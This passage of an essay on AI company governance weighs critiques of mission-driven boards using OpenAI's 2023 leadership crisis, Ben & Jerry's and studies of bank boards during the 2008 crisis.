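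An outside review in 2024 attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the directors who had replaced the old board. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not check the evidence.

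Former directors have continued to say that Altman misled them. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors also testified that he had misled them at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had deceived the board, because Musk's accusation was that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

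The reviewers and the former directors may disagree less than they seem to, because a board that cannot believe what management tells it cannot oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about a particular model. The public evidence does not show whether Toner's account is accurate. If it is, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety, but if not, the directors may have removed a chief executive over an ordinary quarrel.

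### Pressure from staff and investors

Microsoft and the employees could not overrule the board, but both could make its decision useless. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, yet it learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff made the employees' threat to leave credible.

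Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was planning to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. After the dismissal, investors began to back away from buying, and some considered valuing their own holdings at zero.

Greed aside, employees may have signed the letter because they knew Altman, hardly knew the directors, and had no details of what he was supposed to have done. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that letting the company die could not be its duty. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been true under the nonprofit's charter, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

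So the directors were willing to use their strongest power, but they failed after using it. They had no published threshold to cite and no successor whom the staff would follow, and they had done little to win over Microsoft. Withdrawing one model after a bad test would probably have been easier to defend, because the directors could have given a reason and most of the company would have kept running. It might still have failed if Altman had opposed it and the staff had sided with him.

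### Do mission-minded directors do too little?

Many critics expect directors with a social mission to give in to financial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this process "amoral drift" in 2017. Their argument starts with shareholders who dislike harmful businesses but feel responsible only for results they can affect. Suppose a shareholder would give up $100,000 to stop a clean company from becoming a polluter, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers a price that would earn this shareholder an extra $10,000. If the shareholder's stake has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, refusing the offer is worth $10 to them, so they sell.

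If every shareholder reasons this way, the bidder wins even though most would have preferred a clean company. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and start polluting before anyone bids. Hart and Zingales suggested preventing this with special voting shares, protected charters or boards modeled on charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried versions of all three.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these protections guard against the wrong people. Ordinary shareholders were a minor threat to OpenAI and Anthropic when both companies were private. Employees and suppliers who own shares, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", are more dangerous to the mission because they want profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. Startups can hardly avoid creating them, since they rarely have enough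 cash to match what larger companies pay and so offer shares as well.

The theory describes Anthropic's position since it went public fairly well. A hostile bidder poses little threat, because the founders control just over half the votes on general matters. But the staff still own shares, and the company still rents computing power from firms that have invested in it. If the trust's directors stopped a best-selling model, engineers and cloud suppliers would be best placed to resist, rather than pension funds.

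But drift is hard to prove. A board that approves a profitable model may have given in to its staff or may have judged the model safe, and its published decision would look the same either way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own account of OpenAI's crisis as speculation. It attributes the employees' revolt mainly to their shares, though loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision could also have led them to sign their letter.

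Tallarita concludes more broadly that independence from investors and executives is not enough, because it removes reasons to do harm without giving directors a reason to pursue the social goal. He suggests incentives tied to that goal and outside scrutiny of directors' decisions. He also thinks companies should try to make safety profitable. But he doubts that any of this can replace government in the long run, and if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to shut it down.

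### Or do they do too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that mission-minded directors may do too little, but they worry more that directors will do too much. They study "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Nobody can dismiss guardians for bad judgment, and a mission like benefiting humanity is too vague a basis for rewarding them when they decide well. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

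Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of 11 members, nine of whom would choose their own successors. Unilever ran the business, while the board protected the company's social mission and brand. This worked without open conflict for two decades. In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank by not renewing the license of the company's Israeli manufacturer. Unilever objected. Israeli law prohibits refusing to sell in particular areas, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

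Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and the manufacturer sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving the manufacturer the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The board sued Unilever twice, and in 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors cost Unilever a great deal and also made permanent the sales they had wanted to end.

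They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and most of the board left. Several safety-minded researchers eventually left too, including Sutskever and Murati, who started competing companies. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, written in the same month, called the affair an own goal for AI safety. It predicted that anyone in Silicon Valley with serious concerns about safety would struggle to be taken seriously. Christiano's appointment three years later suggests that this prediction was too gloomy, at least about OpenAI.

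### Two failures out of two

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors cannot remove the guardians at the first two, and both had a public crisis. Two cases are weak evidence that such arrangements usually fail, because even if only a third of them failed, two out of two would fail one time in nine. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that other guardians might do well, perhaps indefinitely.

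The record looks different when measured by year rather than by company. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before their crisis and OpenAI's about four, so there were two failures in a combined 25 years, or 8% a year. At that rate, just over half of such boards would fail within a decade. That is still high, but an estimate based on two failures could easily be several times too high or too low.

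The sample is so small partly because Fried and Reiter's definition excludes Hershey, which a trust controls, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. Both companies are successful. The exclusion is reasonable because the trust and the foundation need the companies' profits to pay for a school and medical research, so their missions seldom conflict with making money. But it means the problem may be a mission that costs investors money, rather than self-appointed boards themselves.

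What counts as failure is also debatable. Fried and Reiter concede that harm to investors alone does not, since guardians exist to sacrifice some profit. The amount of harm is uncertain too. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same week. A news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. According to Gioino, state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments, less than 1% of the company's value. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

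Ben & Jerry's directors failed completely if their mission was to get the ice cream out of the settlements, but partly succeeded if they mainly wanted their own company to stop selling there. The manufacturer now owns the local business, but he did not get the rights to the English version of the brand.

The dismissal's effect on OpenAI should be judged against what would have happened if the board had done nothing. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. The crisis also drew attention to the nonprofit's control of the company, which may have made it easier for two attorneys general to insist on keeping that control in 2025 and to secure the safety committee's veto. If so, the dismissal could have helped the mission. Nobody can show this either, but it is about as plausible as the claim that the directors made OpenAI less safe.

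If the review was right that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, they did what any board may do, and OpenAI is a poor example of guardians carrying a mission too far. Fried and Reiter reply that double trouble followed whatever the motive, and they doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused such a crisis. That seems likely, since directors who answered to Microsoft would at least have told it before they acted.

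### Why both critiques use the same case

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats OpenAI's crisis as evidence that money defeats mission-minded directors, while Fried and Reiter use it to show that such directors can be reckless. We can't tell from the crisis which reading is right, because both depend on the fact that the people who make a company valuable can leave it. Directors may never act if they expect a walkout, or may act and lose if they don't.

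The two groups of critics would therefore give a board opposite advice. Those worried about drift want to protect directors more firmly. Fried and Reiter prefer something like Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust. They expect trustees who know this to avoid unreasonable decisions, and investors not to use that power if humanity were really in danger. But investors would have to recognize the danger in time, and if a test score were 68 against a stop level of 67, many would probably see a false alarm.

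Making directors more willing to act does little if their decision doesn't last. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a board orders a necessary stop, and a 30% chance that the order, once given, stays in force despite the reaction of staff and investors. The stop then works 18% of the time. Raising the chance that directors order it to 90% would increase this to 27%, while instead doubling the chance that the order lasts would increase it to 36%. A board could make an order more likely to last by publishing the threshold in advance, explaining it to employees before any model crosses it, and making sure that a cloud supplier cannot cancel the company's contract because of a stop.

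Rivals limit what stopping a project can achieve. Fried and Reiter point out that engineers can take an abandoned project to another company, and that guardians at one or two developers will do little good if the others continue. Sutskever and Murati, who had first-hand experience of OpenAI's guardians, did not create any at their own companies.

### What studies of bank boards found

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of their boards, but economists have studied hundreds of banks, many of which came close to failure in 2008. The results do not support a simple rule that a more independent or more expert board makes a company safer.

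The most encouraging study concerns the people who manage risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and well paid relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and included a director with banking experience. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days.

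Banks with higher scores in 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next. But a cautious bank may be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer. If so, the bank's existing caution explains part of its lower risk, and a reckless bank that created the same job would not become equally safe.

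Financial expertise on boards, however, was associated with more risk-taking before the financial crisis. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, compared American bank holding companies by how many of their independent directors had a background in finance. Banks with more of these experts performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve their plans, so the experts seem to have supported the risks themselves.

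In *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe*, Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of 164 large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. The worst-performing quarter of the banks lost about 87% on average, and the best-performing quarter lost about 17%. Among banks whose boards a ratings firm had assessed, those with boards rated friendlier to shareholders did significantly worse, and they had not been less risky before the crisis.

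These results are less strange when shareholders can pass some of their losses to others. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, of which $90 million comes from insured deposits and $10 million from shareholders. It makes a bet with equal chances of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million, which is an average loss of $5 million. But if the bet fails, shareholders lose only their $10 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $20 million, so shareholders gain $5 million on average. A director who understands finance and is loyal to shareholders has good reason to approve the bet.

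The crisis studies cannot prove this happened. Banks with complicated businesses may have recruited more financial experts because they needed them, and those businesses may then have suffered most. Losses in a single crisis also depend on which risks happen to go wrong. Beltratti and Stulz think the shareholder-friendly boards probably took risks that looked profitable at the time but turned out badly.

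The best evidence on whether risk committees and chief risk officers affect bank risk comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared changes in risk at banks that had to add a committee or officer with changes at banks that did not. They found no causal effect on risk from either.

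### Can the studies agree?

Ellul and Yerramilli's result and the Dodd-Frank result can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli gave points for pay and seniority, which are signs of real power, while the law required banks to fill a position, which a bank could do with someone traders ignored. Supervisors may also have been pushing every bank to take less risk after the crisis, which would hide the effect of a new committee. A study can also miss a modest benefit when only a limited number of banks were forced to change.

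Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to have a safety committee. The Dodd-Frank study suggests that a law requiring only a committee might change very little. However, banks already had supervisors, capital rules and internal auditors before Dodd-Frank, so one more committee had less to add. A safety committee could matter more at an AI company whose board has no regular way of discussing dangerous models.

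The findings about financial experts probably carry over better. A director who has spent years building AI models may fully understand a test result and still favor release, out of enthusiasm or because rivals are close behind. Christiano's expertise is mostly in how AI goes wrong, unlike that of a director chosen for success at selling it. A board should therefore ask how much a candidate knows, what they are expert in, and who gains from their decisions.

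The banks' independent directors were independent of management but often served shareholders faithfully, and shareholders could gain from risks whose losses fell on others. AI companies face the same conflict, because most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters is meant to address this conflict. No bank in these studies had such a rule, so the studies offer little evidence on whether directors would follow it.

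The researchers also did not measure harm to the public. Share prices reflected investors' losses in the crisis. By that measure, a bank that lost money by being careful would have looked worse than one that profited from a risk that never went wrong.
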